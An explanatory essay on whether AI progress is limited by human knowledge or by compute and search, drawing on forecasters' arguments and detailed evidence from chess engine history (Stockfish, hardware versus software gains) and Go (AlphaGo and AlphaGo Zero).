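# Is AI Progress Limited by Human Knowledge or by Compute and Search? The Evidence from Games, Mathematics and Research

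## The two views and what would tell them apart

AI systems now outperform the best people at chess, Go and parts of mathematics. Many of them began by learning from people, through recorded games, labelled images or written text, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think human knowledge limits AI progress, because a system that learns from people has little left to learn once it has absorbed what they know. Others think the limits are computing power and search. They argue that a system that can try things and see what worked can keep learning after it has exhausted the human records.

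Forecasters care which view is right because each implies a different path of progress. If human knowledge is the limit, a system should improve quickly while it catches up with experts and then slow down near their level. If compute and search are the limit, it should keep improving past expert level for as long as developers keep adding hardware. "Limit" here means the input whose increase would raise performance most, given the present levels of the others. The limit can differ between domains and change over time within one.

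### How AI systems learn and search

In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce recorded human behaviour. A Go program learns to predict the move a strong player made, and a large language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the model plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves.

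Reinforcement learning needs a score, which can come from a verifier, a procedure that distinguishes good outcomes from bad without relying on human opinion. The rules of chess determine who won, and a timing test shows which of two programs runs faster. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Nobody has a comparable way to score a business plan or a poem.

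Search means generating many candidate moves, proofs or programs and comparing them before choosing one. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a chess program that he and two classmates wrote in 2001 and that beat their professor. The program listed every possible four-move sequence and scored each final position by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then worked backwards, assuming that White would always pick the move leading to the highest score and Black the lowest. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead means scoring roughly 1.5 million positions, and each further move multiplies that number by about 35.

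Even this program combined human knowledge with the computer's search through possible moves. One reader replied to Lee that nothing in the rules of chess makes a rook worth five points. Players arrived at that figure over many years of games, and the students copied it into their code.

Developers use training compute to produce a model and test-time compute afterwards to work on a single problem or move. Lee's program used only test-time compute. A modern language model uses a great deal of both. At test time, it can write out long chains of reasoning, or many separate answers, before giving a final answer. Distillation links the two stages by training a new model on the outputs of a stronger model or a search, so that the new model produces immediately what previously took a long computation.

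For games there is a convenient yardstick. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and a player with a lead of $d$ points has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. Lee quotes ratings of 3545 for the chess program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, then the top human player. The lead of 706 points implies that Stockfish would score about 98%, leaving Carlsen fewer than two points in a hundred games. (The figure is rough, because testers rate chess programs mostly in games against other programs.) The scale has no top, which makes it useful here. An exam on which experts score 95% has almost no room to show whether a system kept improving after it passed them.

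"Superhuman" can mean two things. In the ordinary sense, a system is superhuman if it does better than the best individual person. It passes the human knowledge frontier only if it does better than everything that all people together currently know or can do. A medical system that had absorbed what every specialist knows would outperform any single doctor across the whole of medicine but still contain nothing new to medicine. Such a system would be consistent with the view that human knowledge limits AI progress.

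### The argument from knowledge

Lee grants that chess programs play far better than people, but thinks their success has misled forecasters. Chess has perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, so better algorithms and more computing power can always produce a stronger player. For translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. He gives the example of a physics student who quickly learns the discoveries of Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, then slows down at the frontier, where she has to make her own. If 20 textbooks took her there, another 180 would not take her further, because they mostly repeat physics she already knows. Lee expects AI systems to plateau around human level on many tasks for the same reason.

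The plateau is a different worry from running out of text. Lee mentions an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 9 trillion words of high-quality data existed and that language models would reach this limit around 2026. He suspects that better learning methods will keep the shortage from being a real constraint. The plateau would remain, since it comes from the content of the text rather than its volume.

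Lee argues that new knowledge past the frontier has to come from trying things in the world, which is slow. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a light-bulb filament. A start-up finds out whether customers want a product by selling it to them. A computer cannot play out such trials in advance the way a chess engine plays out moves. Lee thinks AI may eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and he does not claim that people have some ingredient machines lack. But he disputes that computing power alone could get AI there quickly.

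The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel offered apparent evidence for a plateau. In *Questions about the Future of AI* (April 2025), he asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made "a single new discovery", a question he had put to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than a year earlier. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice all sorts of connections. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he gave the example of someone who noticed that magnesium deficiency has an effect on the brain that resembles a migraine, and so thought of treating migraines with magnesium supplements.

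Patel got several answers, few of which satisfied him. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people also miss connections until they happen to think of both ideas at once. There are far too many pairs of facts to try them all, so discovery depends on good rules of thumb about which to try, much as a chess engine has to choose which moves to examine. Patel replied that people still make such connections with a tiny fraction of the models' knowledge. Someone else suggested that smart, widely read people had already found the easy connections. Patel found that implausible, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of known facts. The reply that has held up best came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He suggested asking what the model was trained to do, and argued that training a model to predict text does little to reward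 connecting distant ideas.

Patel's puzzle only partly fits Lee's argument. The models had stopped about where Lee would expect, at the edge of what people had written down. But they held more knowledge than any living scientist and had discovered less, so something besides knowledge must have been missing. Patel saw that their failure to use this enormous advantage could mean either that they were not really intelligent or that they would pull far ahead once they were.

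The premise of the question no longer holds. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a conversation with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel said that AI had now done the kind of thing he had asked for. He cited its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He admitted that he was now "totally moving the goalpost", and named posing interesting problems and inventing new concepts as the next tests.

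### The argument from compute and search

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, bases his case on a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their knowledge of a domain into a program, which helps right away and is satisfying to do. Over the years progress stalls, and a method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, the methods that can make use of more of it win in the long run. Search and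 learning are the two that seem able to do so without limit.

Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers put into a program by hand. A language model instead learns human knowledge from trillions of words, using a general method and a great deal of compute. Sutton's history could therefore be entirely correct and Lee's plateau could still occur, because the model's knowledge would still come from what people had written.

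Six years later Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, addressed this gap. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) they agree with Lee more than one might expect. They think that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, and that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data is approaching its limit. No dataset contains a theorem that nobody has proved. They also see a second limit in a common form of reinforcement learning, in which people score an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way, they write, "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

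Silver and Sutton's remedy is to reward AI systems for the consequences of their actions, such as exam results for a tutor, resting heart rate for a health adviser, or measured strength for a materials designer. They argue that a system trained only on human reasoning would have explained a physical problem through spirits five thousand years ago, through God a thousand years ago, and through Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. People got beyond each stage by making and testing hypotheses, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

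Both camps expect human data to run out, and both say further progress must come from contact with the world. They disagree about how much time and effort that contact takes. Silver and Sutton see grounded signals everywhere, while Lee expects years of prototypes and failed experiments. Silver and Sutton concede part of Lee's point when they write that self-play mastered many games, but its methods did not carry over from closed problems with a precisely defined reward to open-ended ones.

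Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further and argue that even imitation need not stop at human level. In an online supplement to the book, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they imagine an AI trained on everything written up to 1601 and asked to predict the next entry in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's record of the position of Mars. Brahe never found the laws that govern the planets. But training strengthens whatever makes predictions more accurate, and a model that had learned how planets move would predict the entries better than Brahe could. So a system can learn from a person's records something the person did not know. They also point to AlphaGo, which trained on human games and still beat the best players, and to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and became stronger still. They think the real limits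 are things like the system's design and the amount of computation it can use.

The argument establishes only a possibility, which is all it is meant to do. In research cited with the argument, models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, so good predictions do not guarantee that a model has found the law. Brahe's journal is also a special kind of human text. Its numbers record the observed positions of Mars, so an error in the model's astronomy would show up as an error in its predictions. Much of what people write, such as opinion or advice, can't correct a model in this way.

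### The source of the training signal

If that is right, it is useful to ask what corrects a system when it is wrong. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures AI capabilities, uses this to distinguish two kinds of model. A knowledge-sharing model has human judgement as its standard of truth, so it can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely beyond. A knowledge-creating model trains directly against some ground truth, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and can extend what people know. Cunningham calls the difference a matter of degree and thinks developers are moving towards knowledge-creating models.

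He illustrates it with three people who each have a speciality. The knowledge-sharing model matches the best of the three on every task. Like the imaginary medical system above, it is therefore better overall than any one of them, but it never outperforms all three on the same task. A knowledge-creating model does so on at least some tasks.

The two kinds of model should differ in how much they gain from extra compute. One query to a knowledge-sharing model gives the user what an expert would think, and further queries add little because the answer is already at the frontier of existing knowledge. With a knowledge-creating model, Cunningham expects high returns to spending more on the same problem, so billions of tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models process text) could be worth paying for if many people can use the solution. He limits this to problems with some simple hidden structure,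 a condition Lee would recognise, because thinking harder can't replace collecting more data where the world is irreducibly complicated.

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion from mathematics. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he argues that a system can pass human ability only if something can verify solutions beyond those humans can produce. A fixed collection of human problems and answers cannot do this, because it covers only questions that people have already solved. Hilton thought AI would pass human level in mathematics given enough scale, automatic generation of new problems at finely graded difficulty, and reliable translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements that a computer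 can check. He expected fields where solutions can't be easily verified, such as running a small business, to lag by years.

One commenter doubted that formal checking was necessary, since mathematicians have always improved by checking each other's informal proofs and AI systems might learn to do the same. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted that machine learning is robust enough to rely on informal checking. He disagrees more sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a model could in principle surpass the people it learns from by training on a fixed body of human records. Hilton thinks such records are not enough.

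Recent data support the idea that the training signal matters, but don't show that it is the only thing that matters. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR returned to Patel's question and suggested that the shift towards training against checkable outcomes was one possible reason why discoveries had begun to appear. It looked for changes of pace in public records and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. Algorithm optimisation had not clearly accelerated, although most of its results are about as easy to check as any, using a timing test or a fixed benchmark. METR's possible explanations include uneven spending, uneven difficulty and secrecy inside AI companies. Unless secrecy explains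 the whole difference, easy checking is not enough for fast progress.

### Four tests

The positions disagree about what should happen in any particular domain, and four observations help to separate them.

| Observation | If human knowledge is the limit | If compute and search are the limit | If the training signal decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the human data | Performance ends up well below expert level | Extra compute makes up the loss | Compute makes up the loss only where a verifier exists |
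| Someone adds compute or search | Gains fade near expert level | Gains continue | Gains continue where a verifier can pick out the better attempts |
| The system reaches human level | Progress slows | Progress continues at a similar pace | Progress slows if the feedback came from people |
| People examine the results | They find ideas that people already had | They find some ideas that are new | They find new ideas of the kinds a verifier can recognise |

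Removing human data is the cleanest experiment, but its results are easy to misread. Human knowledge also enters through the design of the program, the choice of problem and the checking of the answer. METR warns that discoveries made with very generic prompts can depend on this kind of expertise in ways that are easy to miss. Learning speed also needs to be judged separately from final strength, because a system that starts from human examples may reach expert level sooner than one that starts without them and later fall behind it.

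Testing the effect of added compute means comparing the same system at several budgets. If each further gain costs ten times as much as the last, progress has not plateaued, but it is getting more expensive, so it helps to compare the AI's costs with those of people. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon" for this, the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI at improving something. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

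The pace of AI progress at human level has to be interpreted carefully because human ability spans a wide range. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the distance between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI might cross the human range almost overnight. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, found this convincing until he saw figures from the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst players to beating the best. That slow crossing is weak evidence for the knowledge limit, because Lee's argument predicts that progress will slow near the top of the human range, and chess programs kept improving steadily past the champion.

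A system can beat people by doing familiar things faster and with fewer mistakes, by connecting facts that people knew separately, or by forming a new concept. New concepts are the hardest to judge. In their 2026 conversation, Patel and Sanderson discussed Évariste Galois, whose work on which equations can be solved by a formula led to group theory. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree, so a referee who looked only at the result would have seen little reason to prefer Galois's approach. The academy of his day rejected his papers. According to Sanderson, many people worked over the idea for about a century before mathematicians agreed it was good. Neither a proof checker nor a panel of experts can quickly judge such a concept, so the evidence about new ideas comes mostly from moves, proofs and programs, which people can check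 now.

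## Chess engines: hardware, search and human chess knowledge

Chess has the longest record of any domain in which AI has surpassed people. Since the 1950s, programmers have been writing chess engines, which are programs that take a position and return a move. Elo ratings track the engines' progress from beginner level to far above the world champion.

### How a classical engine chooses a move

Classical engines, the kind that led the field until 2020, combine a search through possible moves with an evaluation, a formula that scores the positions where the search stops. Most evaluations start from a piece count like the one in Lee's program:

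$$\text{score} = 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p + \text{adjustments}$$

Here $q$ is the number of White's queens minus the number of Black's, and the other letters are the same differences for rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The adjustments cover things strong players care about, such as an exposed king or a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. Programmers took these ideas from human chess, so most of the human knowledge enters through the evaluation.

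Engines can partly replace human chess knowledge with computing power by searching further ahead. A rule about exposed kings lets an engine mark a position as dangerous several moves before the attack arrives. Without the rule, the engine detects the danger only if it searches far enough ahead to reach the checkmate. That takes a lot of computation, because each extra half-move (a move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 35.

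Alpha-beta search reduces the number of positions an engine must score without changing the move it chooses. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has three replies to each. The engine examines A first and finds that the replies lead to scores of +1, +3 and +4 for White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B leads to −2, so B is worth at most −2, which is worse for White than A. The engine therefore skips the other two replies to B and scores four positions instead of six. Alpha is the highest score White is already guaranteed, beta is the lowest score Black can already limit White to, and the engine abandons a branch once alpha is at least as high as beta.

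The saving grows quickly with depth. To look four half-moves ahead, Lee's program had to score about 1.5 million positions. With alpha-beta, it would have scored only 2,449 if it had always examined the best move first. No engine can order its moves perfectly, but rules of thumb such as "try captures first" help a good deal. These rules are another way programmers build their knowledge of chess into an engine.

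Modern engines also discard moves that merely look bad, which is riskier. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed for more than a decade, does this very aggressively. In their FAQ, Stockfish's developers estimate that an engine which examined every move could look perhaps 8 to 10 half-moves ahead, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish 15.1 reaches a depth of 50 by following only about 1.5 moves at each step on average. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a simpler program would find.

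### What more computing power bought

Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before any computer could run it. Working out each move by hand took him 15 to 30 minutes, even with a search only two moves deep. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a complete game on an IBM mainframe. Forty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 specialised chess processors that together examined 200 million positions a second. But people had written the function those processors used to evaluate positions, and grandmasters had helped prepare the machine's openings.

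Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used this history to estimate how playing strength depends on computing power. They collected ratings for programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against humans up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For computing power they took the number of positions a program examined per second. Across 31 observations, they found that ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points:

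$$\text{Elo gain} \approx 242 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{new computing power}}{\text{old computing power}}\right)$$

Deep Blue's engineers had assumed something similar, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, when they planned their hardware.

Doubling the computing power therefore goes with a gain of about 73 points, since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.301. An engine would need about 5.5 doublings, or 45 times the computing power, to gain 400 points, which is enough to score 91% against its former self. Gaining another 400 points would take another factor of 45, or about 2,000 times the original computing power. Strength rises linearly only while computing power grows exponentially. In this sample, computing power grew by about 38% a year, and the engines gained about 38 points a year.

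Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings, but that doesn't mean hardware caused 88% of the progress. Later programs had both faster machines and better algorithms, so a regression on computing power alone overstates the effect of hardware by including much of the effect of algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They base their causal claim on engineers' experiments with faster machines, and concede that this support is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

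### Old and new engines on the same machine

Running an old engine on a modern computer separates the two causes better. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, did this with Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium processor, while Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on a 2020 machine. In a first match on equal hardware, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the rating gap could not be measured. In a second match, on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind Stockfish, at 2689.

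So roughly 200 times as much computing power raised Rebel by 274 points. The total gap between the old engine on the old machine and the new engine on the new one was 1,215 points, so software accounted for the other 77% of the progress. Rebel gained only about 36 points per doubling of computing power, half the regression estimate. At that rate, a gain of 400 points would take about 2,300 times the computing power (11 doublings), rather than the 45 times implied by the regression.

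Hardware looks more important over a shorter period. hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over that time, and giving the old version eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points, half of the improvement shown on an independent rating list. According to hippke, software accounts for more of the progress over longer periods because each further doubling of computing power adds less to a given engine. These were fast games, however, and slower ones might give a different split between hardware and software.

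Even this experiment can't produce a single correct split between hardware and software. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose questions prompted it, explains why in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Some software improvements help on any machine, while others help only on a large one. Software gains measured on modern hardware include both kinds, while those measured on old hardware come mostly from the first.

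Software also does well in the second kind of test. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a classical engine, could search, to estimate how it would have played on older machines. By his estimate, it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, three years before Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so. He kept the memory at modern levels, which makes the old machine look stronger than it was. He estimated that better algorithms were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

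Computing power was therefore not the only thing holding engines back in the 1990s, since better programs could have played far stronger chess on the same machines. But finding those programs also took a lot of computing. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having the old and new versions play each other, usually for tens of thousands of games, on computers lent by volunteers. People come up with the changes and use the results to decide which to keep. A programmer can find out whether a change helped without being able to judge a grandmaster's move, let alone a better one.

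### From handwritten rules to a trained network

Until 2020 Stockfish still scored positions with rules that *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (Stockfish, 2020) describes as "handcrafted" by experts. That August its developers added a small neural network as an alternative. The network is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs are basic facts about the position, mainly which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes only a few of these inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. The design came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

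Stockfish kept its search, and the network took over scoring positions. This made the engine about 90 points stronger in test matches of 60,000 and 40,000 games, even though, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it roughly halved the search speed. Measuring computing power only by positions per second would therefore have made the change look like a step back.

Training the network required no grandmaster games. Its developers used millions of positions, each scored by an engine after a search of moderate depth. Through this process, called distillation, the network learned to predict the result of the search directly. Combined with its own search, it could outplay the engine with handwritten rules. However, the training still relied indirectly on human chess knowledge to the extent that engines with handwritten evaluations had produced the scores.

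That link soon weakened. For Stockfish 14, released in 2021, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions scored by their own engine with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero. Leela is an open-source engine that learned by self-play, following the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers reported training Stockfish 18 (January 2026) with more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the next major release, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

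Stockfish's developers deleted the handwritten evaluation from the code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki as quoted in a post on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. At 73 points per doubling of computing power, a 250-point gain is equivalent to about 11 times the computing power, and at Rebel's 36 points per doubling, to more than 100 times. Engines had surpassed the world champion using expert rules, but by then developers gained more by replacing those rules than any ordinary hardware upgrade could have given them.

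Stockfish still uses some human chess knowledge. Stockfish 18 added network inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, both concepts that any club player would recognise. People also wrote the search, and the developers take the starting positions for their test games from Lichess's public database. They now use chess knowledge mainly to choose the network's inputs, and training determines how much each feature is worth.

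### Progress through the human range and beyond

If human knowledge set the limit, engines should have slowed down as they approached the best players. Estimates of how long they took to cross the human range differ mainly in where the crossing ends. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counted about four decades, up to the defeat of Kasparov. Her group, AI Impacts, later estimated about 49 years in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That estimate runs from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's best of 2851. Deep Blue's victory in one short match in 1997 did not prove it was the stronger player overall.

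A beginner rated 800 is about 2,100 points below Carlsen's record of 2882. In Thompson and colleagues' regression, that gap corresponds to 29 doublings of computing power, or roughly a 400-million-fold increase.

Progress shows no sign of slowing at the highest ratings. By AI Impacts' figures, the best engines gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the leader on the Swedish list stood at 3558. The early figure is shaky because AI Impacts took the 1957 rating from an unsourced graph. But its *Historic trends in chess AI* also found that ratings on the Swedish list rose in a roughly straight line, apart from one small jump in 2008 that new hardware partly explains.

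Those ratings mix faster machines with better programs. METR looked at software alone, using a series in which every development version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against Stockfish 15 on the same machine with the same thinking time. The engine gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. METR found no acceleration. The developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. (AI agents collected METR's data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.)

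Stockfish was already stronger than any human in 2013, so these 675 points are all above human level. The series holds the playing hardware constant, so the gain did not come from faster hardware during play. Human ingenuity was not the only source, though, because over the same years the developers began training networks and then raised the number of training positions from millions to hundreds of billions.

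Rating points are harder to interpret at this level because top engines now draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly outplayed its opponent, but its 58.5% score corresponds to a lead of only 60 points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390. Draws therefore make progress look smaller than it is, so testers often start games from positions that favour one side, which makes the differences larger again.

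The measured gain also depends on the choice of opponents. hippke found that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, which pit versions of Stockfish against each other, but only 379 ahead on a list that included many different engines. METR's 675 points also come from matches between versions of Stockfish, so matches against a mix of engines might well have shown a smaller gain. The rating scale can also stretch or shrink as draws become more common, so a steady 50 points a year is weak evidence that the underlying rate of improvement was steady.

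Newer versions of Stockfish are still clearly stronger. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 18 as it loses. Handicapping the stronger engine until the match is even gives a measure of the gain that depends much less on the rating scale. Using this method, hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Eight years of work on an already superhuman engine had improved its play as much as five doublings of computing power, during a period when the power of desktop processors doubled three times.

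## Go: what happened when human games were removed

Go offers a cleaner test than chess, where engines combined human knowledge with search for so long that it is hard to say how much each contributed. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat one of the world's best players. The next year DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and was much stronger.

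Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. Before AlphaGo, nobody had found a formula for scoring Go positions that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess, and the best programs reached only strong amateur level.

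### AlphaGo: human games, self-play and search

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo in three stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The first stage was imitation learning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. This produced a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. The network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

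They then copied the network and improved the copy through self-play. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The last stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on human games worked badly because positions from the same game look almost alike and share one result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues solved this by having the improved policy play itself and training the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game.

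During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined, then evaluates that position and uses the result to update the average score of every move that led there. The policy network steered the simulations towards plausible moves, and the value network evaluated the positions they reached. AlphaGo also played each of those positions out to the end of the game with a small, fast network and gave the outcome the same weight as the value network's evaluation.

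The original policy, trained on human games, worked better inside the search than the copy refined by self-play, even though the copy beat it four times out of five. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a range of good moves, whereas self-play had taught the copy to favour a single best one. If they are right, human games in 2016 still supplied a varied list of moves worth examining, which DeepMind's self-play did not.

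AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The search could evidently choose a move that seemed very unlikely based on human games.

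### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped training on human games and merged the two networks into one (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For any position, the new network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win. Its settings start out random, so at first it plays random moves.

Before each training move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

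$$Q(a) + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations so far that include the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $N(a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which few simulations have included, and it shrinks as those simulations accumulate.

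Suppose $c$ is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 10%. Of the first 16 simulations, 15 tried A, with an average result of 0.1, and one tried B, with a result of 0.2. A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/16 = 0.275 and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.4, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps producing good results, it will end up with most of the simulations.

The search therefore usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training uses the difference. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up on B and 400 on A, training pushes the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75% and its probability for A from 70% towards 25%. Once the game is over, training also pushes the network's value for every position in it towards the actual result. Both aims appear in the quantity that training minimises:

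$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result, $v$, with the actual result, $z$. The second compares the network's move probabilities with $\pi_a$, the share of simulations that the search gave each move. The third keeps the network's internal settings, $\theta$, small, which discourages it from memorising games.

The updated network then guides the next round of searches, which find even better moves. Stockfish's developers also trained a network to predict the results of a search, but in AlphaGo Zero the search gets stronger every time the network does. At first the network's outputs are noise, and the only information in the loop comes from the rules of Go, which determine who won. The rules serve as a verifier that takes almost no computation to run, and AlphaGo Zero used it millions of times.

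### Results with and without human games

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 in a match, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat its toughest opponent, AlphaGo Master, 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move.

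| Program | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below that of the program that beat Fan Hui. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that even after 29 million games the network needed search during play to be superhuman.

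As a control, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in recorded human games. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. It also played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours and finished far ahead. The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

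Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence than others. The control network learned mostly from amateur games, and nobody then improved it through self-play. Its defeat is evidence against pure imitation, but it doesn't show whether human games make a good starting point. The 100–0 match is also less informative than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero had a newer network design. When DeepMind trained old and new designs on identical games, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, compared with a total gap of 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days.

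AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from human games and kept some handcrafted Go features. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points implies an expected score of 87%, close to the 89% it achieved in their match. The result does not separate the effect of the human games from that of the handcrafted features. Still, AlphaGo Zero was stronger without either, whereas it should have been far weaker if human knowledge had been the limit.

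AlphaGo Zero still relied on some human knowledge. DeepMind gave it the rules, and its network had a design that came from image recognition research and matched the grid of the board. Training also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. But the program had no advice about strategy, not even the standard rule in earlier programs against filling the safe spaces inside one's own groups.

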